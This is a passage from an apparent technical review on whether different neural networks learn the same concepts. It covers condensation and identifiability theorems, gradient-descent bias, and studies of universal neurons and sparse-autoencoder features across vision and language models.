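The agreement theorem assumes that both agents organise information to keep the amount they retrieve small, which real learners may not do. *Condensation* raises two objections to this assumption. The theory does not count computation, so a clerk could spend a century decoding a short notebook without worsening the score. The retrieval rule also seems artificial. If the clerk could use an index to decide which notebooks to fetch, the best-scoring library would hold a separate compressed answer for every possible question, with no reason to share anything between answers. Demski suggests that counting storage as well as retrieval might bring shared concepts back, but nobody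 has yet worked out that theory.

This second objection seems the more serious for concept universality. Shared concepts appear in the theory because it penalizes an agent for reading the same thing twice within one question, and it isn't obvious that brains or neural networks face a similar penalty. The theory also leaves open how a learner would find a good filing. The number of possible scopes grows quickly, from seven for three observations to more than a million for twenty.

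Condensation is also difficult to apply to individual strings of data, because entropy averages over all possible outcomes and a learner observes only one. An algorithmic version replaces entropy with the length of the shortest program that prints a string. Demski's follow-up essay, *Condensation and relevance* (2026), notes that this version handles repeated flips of a biased coin badly. Recording one flip takes at least one binary symbol even if the coin lands heads 99.999% of the time, so a latent for the bias does not shorten the description. It can do so if each given variable is a string of several flips, but then the concept depends on how someone chose to group the data. The essay proposes symbols of variable cost as a remedy but does not give a full theory of how they would work.

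### Trees, branches and random walks

In realistic data, a single observation rarely determines every latent above it. Eisenstat therefore describes a looser standard, almost perfect condensation, in which a latent only has to be recoverable from any set of more than some number k of the observations in its scope. If any two scopes also differ by more than k observations, Alice's latents should correspond one to one with Bob's, again with the help of the wider latents above them.

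Eisenstat's main worked example uses dice with unknown biases. Each observation is the sum of two dice, each rolled once, and each die contributes to many observations. A die's bias is a latent whose scope is all the sums that include that die. With enough rolls and sufficiently varied pairings, the conditions hold. Eisenstat acknowledges that the example is artificial, and natural ones are scarce.

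For example, suppose the observations are the colours of points in a picture of a tree. One latent gives the tree's rough position and shape, and another gives the details of a branch. Someone who sees no points near the branch may not get the tree's shape right, so k has to be large enough to rule out samples that miss the branch. But showing that the tree latent doesn't depend on the branch latent requires recovering the tree from points that avoid the branch, so k also has to be small. A single k can meet both requirements if the tree is vastly larger than the branch, but no k works if the picture has detail at every scale in between. The number of points is also a crude measure of evidence, because a hundred points crowded together reveal less about a shape than a hundred scattered ones. Eisenstat suggests replacing the count with a condition on how well the points cover the region, but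 agents might then also differ in what they consider good coverage.

A random walk shows what happens without separate scales. Suppose a walker takes 1,024 steps, each up or down at random, and the observations are the walker's positions after each step. Alice's widest latent is the position at step 512. Given that position, the two halves of the walk are independent. She then splits the halves at steps 256 and 768, and keeps splitting until the stretches are short. Bob does the same but first splits the walk at step 500.

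Alice's widest latent doesn't determine Bob's, since twelve random steps separate them and leave his position uncertain by about 3.5 in either direction. Her narrower latents for the positions at steps 496 and 504 together reduce the uncertainty to about 1.4, and finer ones reduce it further. So a few of either agent's latents nearly determine each of the other's, but the latents don't match one to one. Both agents use the same information and divide it sensibly, but Bob could have made his first division at almost any step near the middle. This supports the claim that learners share a pool of information, but it counts against discreteness for data of this kind. Eisenstat leaves open whether a closer correspondence is possible, and whether the same pattern holds for physical systems with structure at every scale, such as a magnet near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism.

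## Identifiability theorems: what networks that predict alike must share inside

The theorems on natural latents and condensation apply to any agent whose latents meet their conditions, but they don't establish whether a trained network has such latents. Identifiability theorems instead start with assumptions about the model's form. A family of models is identifiable if any two members that make the same predictions must have the same internal variables, up to a stated class of transformations.

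For neural networks, that class always includes some harmless changes. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with all their connections, changes the weights but not what the network computes. The size of the class determines how much a theorem implies about shared concepts.

### Equal predictions and linear maps

Most language models and classifiers produce their predictions in the same way. The network turns an input x, such as a passage of text, into a list of M numbers f(x), called its embedding. Each possible output y, such as a next token, has its own list of M numbers g(y), called its unembedding. The score of y is the dot product f(x)·g(y), which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

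p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over every possible output y′.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two such models make identical predictions and their outputs are varied enough, a linear map turns one model's embeddings into the other's, so each number in one embedding is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the other. The theorem covers the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 as well as many image classifiers.

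The proof takes only a few lines. The denominator is the same for every output, so it cancels when one compares two outputs, y₁ and y₂:

log [p(y₁|x) / p(y₂|x)] = (g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x).

If a second model with embedding f* and unembedding g* makes the same predictions, its log ratio is the same, so

(g*(y₁) − g*(y₂))·f*(x) = (g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x).

Each pair of outputs gives one equation of this kind. Now choose M pairs, and let the differences between their unembeddings be the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L* for the second. The M equations become

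L*ᵀ f*(x) = Lᵀ f(x), and therefore f*(x) = (L*ᵀ)⁻¹ Lᵀ f(x).

The matrix in front of f(x) doesn't depend on x, so a single linear map translates every embedding.

The last step works only if L and L* are invertible, so the M differences must be linearly independent in both models. This is the diversity condition, and it requires at least M + 1 possible outputs. The smallest GPT-2 has M = 768 and about 50,000 tokens, which is more than enough outputs. A classifier with ten classes can't meet the condition if its embeddings have more than nine dimensions.

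### What a linear map leaves open

Suppose one model's embedding represents a gear's speed s and temperature T as two numbers, (s, T), and an output has the unembedding (u, v). A second model could use the embedding (s + T, T) and the unembedding (u, v − u). Both models give that output the score su + Tv, so they make the same predictions. But the first number in the second model's embedding is the sum of speed and temperature, and no single number in the first model's embedding represents that sum.

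If a weighted sum recovers the speed from one model, another recovers it from the other model, where speed is the first number minus the second. The same is true of every weighted sum of s and T, so the theorem gives no reason to count speed as a shared concept and s + T as an arbitrary mixture. It supports the claim that learners use the same information, but not that they divide it up in the same way. Sparsity might single out certain directions, since a linear map preserves the number of features needed to build each embedding. But sparsity is an additional assumption, and sparse autoencoders don't reliably find the same features even in one network.

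The theorem also covers only the last layer before the output. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of two sets of activations that correlate most strongly. Across models, the last layers were much more strongly correlated than the three earlier layers examined. This fits the theorem, but only loosely, because the four models differ in width and don't make identical predictions.

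### Linear properties that all equivalent models share

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to models of different widths and dropped the diversity condition. Without that condition, part of the embedding may have no effect on the predictions. For example, if embeddings have three numbers and all differences between unembeddings lie in one plane, the component of an embedding at right angles to that plane adds the same amount to every score, and softmax cancels it. This component can therefore depend on the text in any way. Two models make the same predictions exactly when suitable linear maps relate the parts of their embeddings and unembeddings that affect the predictions.

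This makes it possible to ask which properties of a model must hold in every model with the same predictions. Suppose someone gives a model a text followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" In some models, a linear map plus a constant turns the embedding of the text alone into the part of the embedding of the text and question together that determines the choice between "yes" and "no". A weighted sum of the entries in the text's embedding then predicts how the model will answer once the question is added. Marconato and colleagues proved that either all models with the same predictions have this property or none do, provided that it involves only the parts of the embedding that affect predictions.

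So such a weighted sum isn't a quirk of one network's internal coordinates. However, the theorem doesn't explain why any model should have the property.

Parallel directions carry over less fully between equivalent models. In many language models, the difference between the unembeddings of "easy" and "easiest" is roughly parallel to the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest". If the components of these differences that affect predictions are parallel, the log ratio of the first pair's probabilities is a fixed multiple of the second pair's in every context. All equivalent models share this relation, but the components that don't affect predictions can point in quite different directions.

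Researchers nevertheless often see parallel lines when they plot the directions along which a model's representations vary most. Large distortions in the irrelevant part would hide these lines. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the models may meet the diversity condition after all, or that training or architecture may make some of the equivalent models more likely than others.

### Nearly equal predictions

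Like the guarantee for natural latents, the linear guarantee can fail when predictions differ slightly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) constructs pairs of softmax models whose embeddings stay just as different even as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions shrinks to zero.

A classifier can arrange its embeddings in clusters around a circle, one cluster per class, with each class's unembedding pointing towards its cluster. A second classifier can put the classes in a different order, chosen so that no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. Lengthening all the unembeddings leaves the clusters in place but makes both models more confident in the right class, until they disagree only about how to divide a tiny remaining probability among the wrong classes. In a simulation, increasing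 the length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence between their predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average canonical correlation between the embeddings stayed at about 0.001, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relation.

This is possible because KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely outputs. If one model gives a label a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, the label adds only about 0.00001 bits to the divergence. But the proof of linear identifiability uses log-probabilities, which differ by about 10 bits for that label.

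Nielsen and colleagues also trained classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One network placed trucks between automobiles and ships, while a retrained copy placed them between automobiles and horses. The two had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the average canonical correlation between them was only 0.55. Equally good networks can therefore organise their concepts differently. However, the KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1, so this isn't an example of networks that predict nearly alike. Ten classes also have little room in a plane, so some of the neighbours may have been arbitrary.

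To repair the guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues defined a distance that compares log-probabilities without discounting unlikely outputs. For each label, they rescale the two models' log-probabilities to make them comparable, then take the standard deviation of the difference across inputs. The distance is the largest value among these standard deviations and several related terms, some of which compare the models across labels for a given input. In the circle example, the distance stays near 1.32 as the KL divergence approaches zero.

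If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the embeddings, after a suitable linear change of coordinates in each model, is at most 2Mε. A dissimilarity of 0 means the embeddings match up to rotation and rescaling, and a bound of 1 or more is uninformative. For M = 768, the guarantee is useful only if ε is below about 0.00065. Even the CIFAR-10 networks, with M = 2, were too far apart for the guarantee to apply.

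The usual training loss, like KL divergence, gives little weight to unlikely outputs, so we have no general reason to expect training to make this stricter distance small. In experiments with artificial data, though, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations. Perhaps large networks come to resemble each other for reasons beyond having similar predictions.

### Recovering single concepts from varied data

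To separate speed from blends of speed and temperature, a theorem needs assumptions about how the data arise. Suppose the speeds and temperatures of gears are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, and a learner sees only some unknown function of the two. Rotating the pair by any angle gives two blends that are also independent and normally distributed with the same spread. The learner therefore cannot distinguish speed and temperature from the blends.

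Now suppose the gears come from several factories, and speeds vary more in one of them. Within that factory, the blends are correlated, so a learner that requires independent concepts within each factory must reject them. If the factories differ only in average speed, the blends remain independent, but the learner could still reject them by preferring the description in which the choice of factory affects the fewest concepts.

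Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, developed this kind of argument for data divided into classes. They proved that a learner can recover every concept that depends on the class, except for the order in which the concepts are listed and a reversible rescaling of each one. Their main assumptions are:

- The learner knows the class of each observation, such as which animal a photograph shows.
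- The concepts are independent of each other once the class is known.
- A smooth, reversible function turns the concepts into the observation, so the observation determines every concept.
- The learner's model matches the distribution of observations in every class exactly, and it has no more links between classes and concepts than the real process does.
- The samples show enough variety in how the concepts respond to the classes.
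- For each concept, there is a group of classes in which only one class involves that concept, and the other classes between them involve all the remaining class-dependent concepts.

An example illustrates the last assumption, structural diversity. Suppose sharks involve the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", while turtles involve "ocean" and "shell". A learner that sees only these two classes can separate "predator" and "sleek body" from the turtle's concepts, but not from each other. Adding a third class, of sleek animals that aren't predators, would let the learner isolate "predator".

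If two learners meet all these assumptions, they must recover the same individual concepts, so this result does address discreteness. But the assumptions are hard to meet. Zheng and colleagues note that if all dog breeds share overlapping features such as "barks" and "furry", the data may not be enough to separate the concepts. The independence assumption also seems doubtful for many natural concepts, such as body weight and height, which vary together even within one breed.

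On synthetic data, where the true concepts were known, their method recovered them more accurately when the structural conditions held. They also applied it to five image datasets. In one, of clothing, changing a recovered concept changed the length of a pullover's sleeves. The image results are less conclusive because there were no known true concepts to check them against.

Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Modulation Models*, bring many theorems of this kind into one framework. An attribute a, such as a factory or an experimental treatment, changes the distribution of the hidden concepts c, and the concepts then produce the observations. In their main example,

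p(c|a) ∝ q(c) exp(w_a·c),

where q is a baseline shared by all attributes and w_a describes how attribute a shifts the concepts. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to".

If two models of this form give the same observations, and each observation determines the concepts behind it, there is a translation between their concepts. This translation must preserve the log ratio between the concept distributions for any two attributes a and b. As in the softmax proof, the common factor cancels, so the log ratio is linear in the concepts: (w_a − w_b)·c plus a constant. With enough independent shifts, the translation must be a linear map plus a constant. If the shifts cover only some directions, the result fixes only the part of the concepts along those directions.

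Even with shifts in every direction, the recovered concepts may still be blends. To recover single concepts, Yi and colleagues also assume that the concepts are independent given the attribute and that their distributions vary enough between attributes. Another assumption is that every attribute leaves all combinations of concept values possible, which rules out experiments that set a concept to an exact value. Their paper is purely theoretical.

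Their framework also shows when agreement extends to new treatments. Two models can agree on every observed treatment and disagree about a new one, because nothing so far limits how the new treatment shifts the concepts. But if each treatment changes only its own part of the process, models that agree on the separate treatments must also agree on combinations of them.

None of this transfers directly to language models. The softmax theorem makes no assumption about how the world produces text, but it determines the embeddings only up to a linear map. The theorems that recover individual concepts do so by assuming that the world has a particular structure and that the learner's model shares it. Ordinary language-model training neither requires internal concepts to be independent nor limits their links to known classes.

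### What gradient descent selects

Theorems about training can prove more if the training method favours some models over others that make the same predictions. They can also cover earlier layers, for which Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability as an open problem. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) gives a result of this kind for deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights.

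In such a network, one can multiply a hidden layer's activations by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the next layer. The output stays the same, so the loss does too. Most solutions with the lowest possible loss therefore have hidden representations that don't match those of another network.

Stochastic gradient descent adjusts the weights in small steps, each based on a random sample of the data. To a first approximation, it minimises the loss plus a small multiple of the average squared size of the gradient, which measures how strongly individual examples would change the weights. Among solutions with equal loss, it therefore favours those for which this extra term is smaller.

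The simplest case has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and the output w₂w₁x. Suppose the best fit requires w₁w₂ = 1. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so the extra term is proportional to w₁² + w₂². This sum is 100.01 for weights of 10 and 0.1, but only 2 when both weights are 1. The term therefore favours balanced weights, which fixes the size of the hidden activation. In a wider network, it also limits how much more a layer can stretch some directions than others.

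Ziyin and Chuang prove that at any solution favoured in this way, every hidden layer matches every other, both within a network and between networks, up to rotation and overall scale. The networks may differ in width and depth, and their inputs may be different reversible linear transformations of the same data. This is a stronger match than one up to an arbitrary linear map, because rotation and scaling preserve angles and relative distances. But a rotation can still mix speed with temperature, so the theorem doesn't single out individual concepts either.

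The hidden layers also match for a different reason, which is a bias of the training method. The data and the predictions can't explain the match, because all the solutions compute the same function. This suggests that some of the similarity between trained networks could come from how people train them rather than from the structure of the world.

The result is still far from covering language models. The proof describes the solutions that minimise the modified loss, but it doesn't show that training reaches them. It also requires the prediction errors to be independent of the input, whereas in text the next token is almost certain in some contexts and very uncertain in others. Ziyin and Chuang identify several other factors that break the perfect match, including weight decay (a common penalty on large weights) and differences in the information the networks receive. They cite a similarity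 score of about 0.2 for real models, where a perfect match would score 1. However, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, point out that trends in such similarity depend on the measure.

At the favoured solutions, the middle layers of a deep linear network also do nothing more than rotate and rescale their input, so it is less surprising that they all match. In a language model, the layers between input and output do much of the computation, and in the GPT-2 comparison those earlier layers were less alike than the last one.

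## Neurons that recur across separately trained networks

The identifiability theorems for language models cover only the last layer before the output. Researchers have compared trained networks neuron by neuron to find out how much their earlier layers agree. A neuron is a single unit in a hidden layer.

### Four image classifiers compared unit by unit

In an early study, *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared four image classifiers of the same design. All four learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but started from different random weights. Their final accuracies ranged from 58.7% to 58.8%.

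Li and colleagues ran the same images through the networks and calculated the Pearson correlation between units in the same layer of two networks. This correlation is 1 when two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 when they have no linear relation. It ignores scale, so two units can match even if one has much larger activations.

Li and colleagues paired the units in two ways. Many-to-one matching gives each unit in the first network its most correlated partner in the second, even if several units share a partner. One-to-one matching uses each unit only once and maximises the total correlation. The two methods gave many units the same partner, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. They suggest that one network might use six units to represent faces and the other only five, which would leave the sixth with an almost unrelated partner.

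Some units had nearly perfect counterparts and others had none. In the first layer, 17% of units had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

Li and colleagues also tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. In the first two layers, a few units were enough for a fairly good prediction, averaging 4.7 in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Small groups of units could therefore carry similar information even where single units didn't match. In the deeper layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not fully explain why.

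*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) reports that later studies of vision models reached mixed conclusions. Some found very little similarity between networks with different starting weights. Another found that parts of different networks could be joined with a linear layer with little loss of accuracy, which suggests the networks held similar information.

### Curve detectors

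A high correlation doesn't prove that two units detect the same thing. Olah and colleagues noted in *Zoom In* that a fur texture detector and a dog body detector could be highly correlated because dogs have fur. They proposed working out what a feature does before looking for it in other networks.

Their main example was a family of units in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges, each at a particular orientation. They tested this interpretation in several ways:

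- They generated images that maximised a unit's activation, and the images contained curves. The photographs that activated it most did too.
- They drew artificial curves. The units responded near the expected orientation, and only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners.
- They rotated photographs. As one unit's activation fell, that of the unit for the next orientation rose.
- They examined the weights. Each unit combines simpler curve detectors arranged along a curve, and later units use its output to detect circles and spirals.
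- They set the weights by hand to follow this algorithm, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals.

High-low frequency detectors also recur across separately trained networks. They respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and smooth texture on the other, and seem to help find the edge of an object against a blurred background. Few people would have guessed that such a feature existed, so its recurrence is more interesting than that of curve detectors.

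Olah and colleagues found both kinds of detector in four network designs: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also saw a couple of low-level features form in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. But they called this evidence "anecdotal", because they had not yet compared features and circuits across networks systematically. They also left open whether most features recur across networks or mainly simple ones like these.

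Two follow-up articles studied these neurons in more depth. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined how they respond to curves of different orientations and radii. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reconstructed InceptionV1's full curve-detection algorithm from its weights. This work makes the interpretation of the units in InceptionV1 much more secure, but it doesn't measure what share of a network's features recur in other networks.

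### Matches between models with different tasks

Networks trained on the same task might share features only because the task requires them. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) therefore compared eight vision models trained in different ways. Some learned from labels, some from captions and some from images alone, and three were trained to generate images.

The researchers used a generator to produce images, showed them to the other models, and correlated activations at each position in the image. They kept a pair of neurons only if each was among the other's five closest matches. After grouping duplicates, they typically found about 50 shared concepts for a given set of images, including heads, hands, shirts, contours and shading.

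The researchers could also use the matched neurons to edit images. When they adjusted a generator's input to lower the activation of one matched neuron, the beer disappeared from a glass. But some matches may reflect things that merely occur together. In one picture of a dog with its mouth closed, neurons in two models both responded where the tongue would normally be. Most of the models were also trained on ImageNet, so the study varied the task much more than the data.

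### Universal neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues took the opposite approach and compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices in training. They expected this to give a rough upper limit on how many neurons would recur across models that differed more.

They recorded activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four. With tens of thousands of candidates, the best match can be fairly good by chance, so they computed a baseline by replacing the neurons in each layer of the other copies with random mixtures of those neurons and again taking the highest correlation. A neuron's excess correlation is its highest correlation averaged over the four copies, minus the same average for the mixtures. For example,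 a neuron with averages of 0.80 and 0.25 has an excess correlation of 0.55.

This baseline bears on whether two networks share particular directions, which the linear identifiability theorems leave open. Random mixtures of neurons carry essentially the same information as the neurons themselves, so two networks could share all their information without any neuron having a positive excess. A large excess shows that the networks also share a particular direction.

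Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, another small language model, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

The researchers acknowledged that there is no principled cut-off, and the choice strongly affects how many neurons count as universal. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis on five copies of GPT-2 small taken three-quarters of the way through training. They counted 11.3% of neurons as universal with a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7% with 0.5 and 2.4% with 0.6.

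Universal neurons are usually inactive but occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that detect a single feature. Many respond to a particular word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet have their own universal neuron. Others respond to the previous token, the position in the text, grammatical features such as plurals, or topics such as places in Canada.

In later layers, almost all universal neurons directly raise or lower the scores of a group of possible next tokens. One raises the scores of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years, and another lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening bracket. Gurnee and colleagues also found a neuron that makes GPT-2 less confident about the next token while hardly changing which tokens it ranks highest.

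Many of these features depend on the token vocabulary, which all five models shared. A neuron that responds to a single letter is therefore better evidence that training is repeatable than that different learners form the same concepts.

Nandan and colleagues found that more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal later in training. Zeroing the outputs of all universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing those of all the other neurons had little effect. The second result is surprising, since it implies that the model barely needs about 94% of the neurons.

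### A growing number but a shrinking share

Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether larger models would have fewer universal neurons. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, addressed this question with language models of up to about 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. They compared models from different families, such as Pythia and OPT, by aligning the texts to account for differences in how the models split words into tokens. They also matched neurons in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. The 2023 method had failed on these models.

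Two neurons counted as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart. The number of matches grew roughly as N^α, where N is the number of neurons and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. With α = 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matches, so the share of neurons with a match falls by about 60%.

The same pattern appeared between pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their seed. In the smallest pair, 517 of 3,072 neurons matched, or 17%. In the largest, 5,178 of 98,304 matched, or 5.3%, compared with 106 before training. GPT-2 medium has the same number of neurons, but only 1.3% of them passed the test used by Gurnee and colleagues. The matching rule probably explains part of the difference, because two neurons can be each other's closest counterpart without being strongly correlated.

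Dravid and colleagues explain the shrinking share by superposition. In their mathematical model, the r-th most important feature has importance r^(−β), with β > 1. The score s_r measures how cleanly a single neuron isolates that feature. The network chooses the scores to maximise

Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN,

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making an already clean feature cleaner brings little benefit. The best solution is

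s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features up to a cut-off r₀, and s_r = 0 for the rest.

This solution uses a budget roughly proportional to r₀^β, so r₀ grows as N^(1/β). If a neuron can be matched only when it isolates a feature cleanly enough, the number of matches also grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than N. The measured exponents correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2.

The model also implies that matched neurons should become more selective in larger networks while the rest remain mixed, and the researchers found this pattern in language and vision models. In one test, they used a single matched neuron from Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript from code in several languages. It scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines accuracy and completeness, compared with 0.09 for an unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript.

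However, the explanation assumes that the networks learn the same features. It shows how the proportion of matched neurons could fall even if the features were exactly the same, but it can't show that they are. The proportion would also fall if larger networks learned more features that were unique to each of them.

### Why a failed match is ambiguous

If a neuron has no counterpart in another network, that network may lack the concept or may spread it over many neurons. *Zoom In* describes such spreading within a single network, InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects cars, and the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Comparing the two layers neuron by neuron could miss the car feature even though both contain it.

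Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how much this can lower a matching score. Suppose one network has a neuron that responds only to cars, and the other has a neuron that responds equally to cars, dogs and clocks. If the three features are uncorrelated and vary equally, the correlation between the neurons is 1/√3, or about 0.58. For a mixture of n features it is 1/√n, so with five features it falls to about 0.45, which is below a cut-off of 0.5 even before a baseline is subtracted.

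Two networks can also mix the same features in different combinations. If a neuron in one network combines features 1 and 2 and a neuron in the other combines features 2 and 3, the correlation between the two neurons is only 0.5.

To test whether this happens in practice, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to represent 64 known features with 8, 16 or 32 neurons. The two networks in each pair arranged their shared features differently. They then used sparse autoencoders to separate the features, and compared the features instead of the neurons. The matching score rose sharply for the pairs with 16 and 32 neurons but fell for the pair with 8, perhaps because those networks had few features in common.

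They repeated the test on pairs of ImageNet classifiers that differed only in random seed. For a vision transformer, the score rose in both layers they examined. For ResNet50, it rose in a deep layer but fell in an intermediate one, where the neurons may already have been fairly well separated.

These results suggest that neuron counts underestimate how much networks share, especially in deep layers. But nobody knows the true features of the image classifiers, and Longon and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders may have constructed new features instead of recovering existing ones. The autoencoders also introduce errors. Features extracted from one network generally predicted the other's neurons better than the first network's neurons did, but the predictions usually became worse when the researchers replaced the neurons in both networks with extracted features.

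## Features found by sparse autoencoders: how many recur

Comparing single neurons can miss what two networks share, so researchers have also used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to extract features from language models and then counted how many recur across models. The counts depend on the SAE as well as on the models.

### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

An SAE takes a layer's activations on one token, a list of numbers x, and tries to rebuild the list from a few directions in a large dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the calculation and the training loss as

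z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α R(z).

The first line is the encoder, which computes how active each feature is. The function σ sets negative values to zero. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the feature directions (the columns of W_dec), each weighted by its activation in z. The two b terms are constant offsets. The loss L is the squared reconstruction error plus α times a penalty R(z). In the original design, R(z) is the sum of the feature activations, known as the L1 penalty.

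For example, an SAE could rebuild the activations (3, 4) as 3 times the direction (1, 0) plus 4 times the direction (0, 1), or as 5 times the single direction (0.6, 0.8). Both reconstructions are exact, but the feature activations add up to 7 in the first and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours the single feature.

A popular variant, TopK, replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest feature activations (k is often 64) and sets the rest to zero.

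Neither loss measures what the network does with its activations. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction from few features, and researchers hope that the sparsest description will use the network's own features.

### Pairing features across language models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared models from the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families. Their method has five steps:

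1. Take an SAE for one layer of each model.
2. Run the same text through both models and record the feature activations.
3. Pair each feature with the feature in the other model whose activations correlate most strongly with its own.
4. Discard pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose strongest tokens have no word in common, and pairs in which several features share a partner.
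5. Compare how the two SAEs arrange the directions of the remaining features, and repeat the comparison with random pairings as a baseline.

The last step used two scores, SVCCA and RSA. SVCCA drops the directions in which the features vary least, then applies canonical correlation analysis to measure how closely the two arrangements are linearly related. RSA lists the distances between all pairs of features in each model and correlates the two lists.

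For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings, and the RSA score was 0.195, against 0.0004. Middle layers generally matched best. Small groups of features on one topic often matched too. In Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 pairs of features related to emotions had an SVCCA score of 0.83, against 0.15 when shuffled. But 21 pairs related to countries in two Gemma models scored 0.39, against 0.17, a difference that could be due to chance.

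These scores describe only the feature pairs that remained after filtering, typically about 20% of the total and only 7% in a comparison of two Llama models. SVCCA scores can also be high when one model's arrangement of features is a stretched version of the other's. RSA scores, which require relative distances to agree, were much lower. The results support a loose correspondence among the features that match best, but they don't show that the models share most of their features.

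### A Transformer compared with a Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared two models with different designs. Pythia-160M is a Transformer, in which each position in the text can draw information directly from earlier positions. Mamba-130M instead carries a running state along the text and updates it at every token. Both models learned from the same text and use the same tokens.

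Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 24,576 features on every layer of Pythia and Mamba. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activations correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens. More than 55% of Pythia's features had a match with a correlation above 0.7. When they compared neurons instead, fewer than 15% had a match with a correlation above 0.4.

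They also repeated the search with smaller differences between the two sides:

| What differs from the original Pythia SAEs | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the training of the SAEs | 0.806 |
| The SAEs and the random seed of the Pythia model | 0.725 |
| The SAEs and the whole model (Mamba) | 0.681 |
| Random features of the same number and sparsity | below about 0.2 |

The Mamba average falls 0.319 short of a perfect match. Two sets of SAEs trained on the same model already fall 0.194 short, about 60% of that gap. Replacing Pythia with Mamba lowers the average by only 0.044 more than retraining Pythia does.

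The best matches were mostly simple features, such as those that respond to a single word. Features for broader themes had lower correlations, partly because two features can respond to the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. For this reason, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that belonged to only one of the two designs.

They also compared one circuit. When token A is followed by B and appears again later in a text, language models tend to predict B. In a Transformer, one component stores information about A at the position of B. When A reappears, a second component finds the position with this information and copies the token at that position, B.

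Wang and colleagues looked for Mamba's version by replacing activations, one path at a time, with those from a text in which A or B was different, and measuring how much the prediction of B weakened. Replacing the running state in layer 17 had the largest effect. In that layer, a step that mixes neighbouring tokens combines A and B and writes them into the state one position after B. The state then carries the pair forward until A reappears.

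Both models therefore store B together with the token before it and retrieve it in the same way, but they use different parts and Mamba does it one position later. This fits weak universality, but the comparison covers only one simple circuit, and Wang and colleagues did not measure the similarity numerically.

### Retraining the SAE on the same model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same language model, using the same data in the same order, and changed only the SAEs' random seed. They then paired features one-to-one across SAEs to make their directions as similar as possible, once using the encoders and once using the decoders. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions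 and 0 for perpendicular ones.

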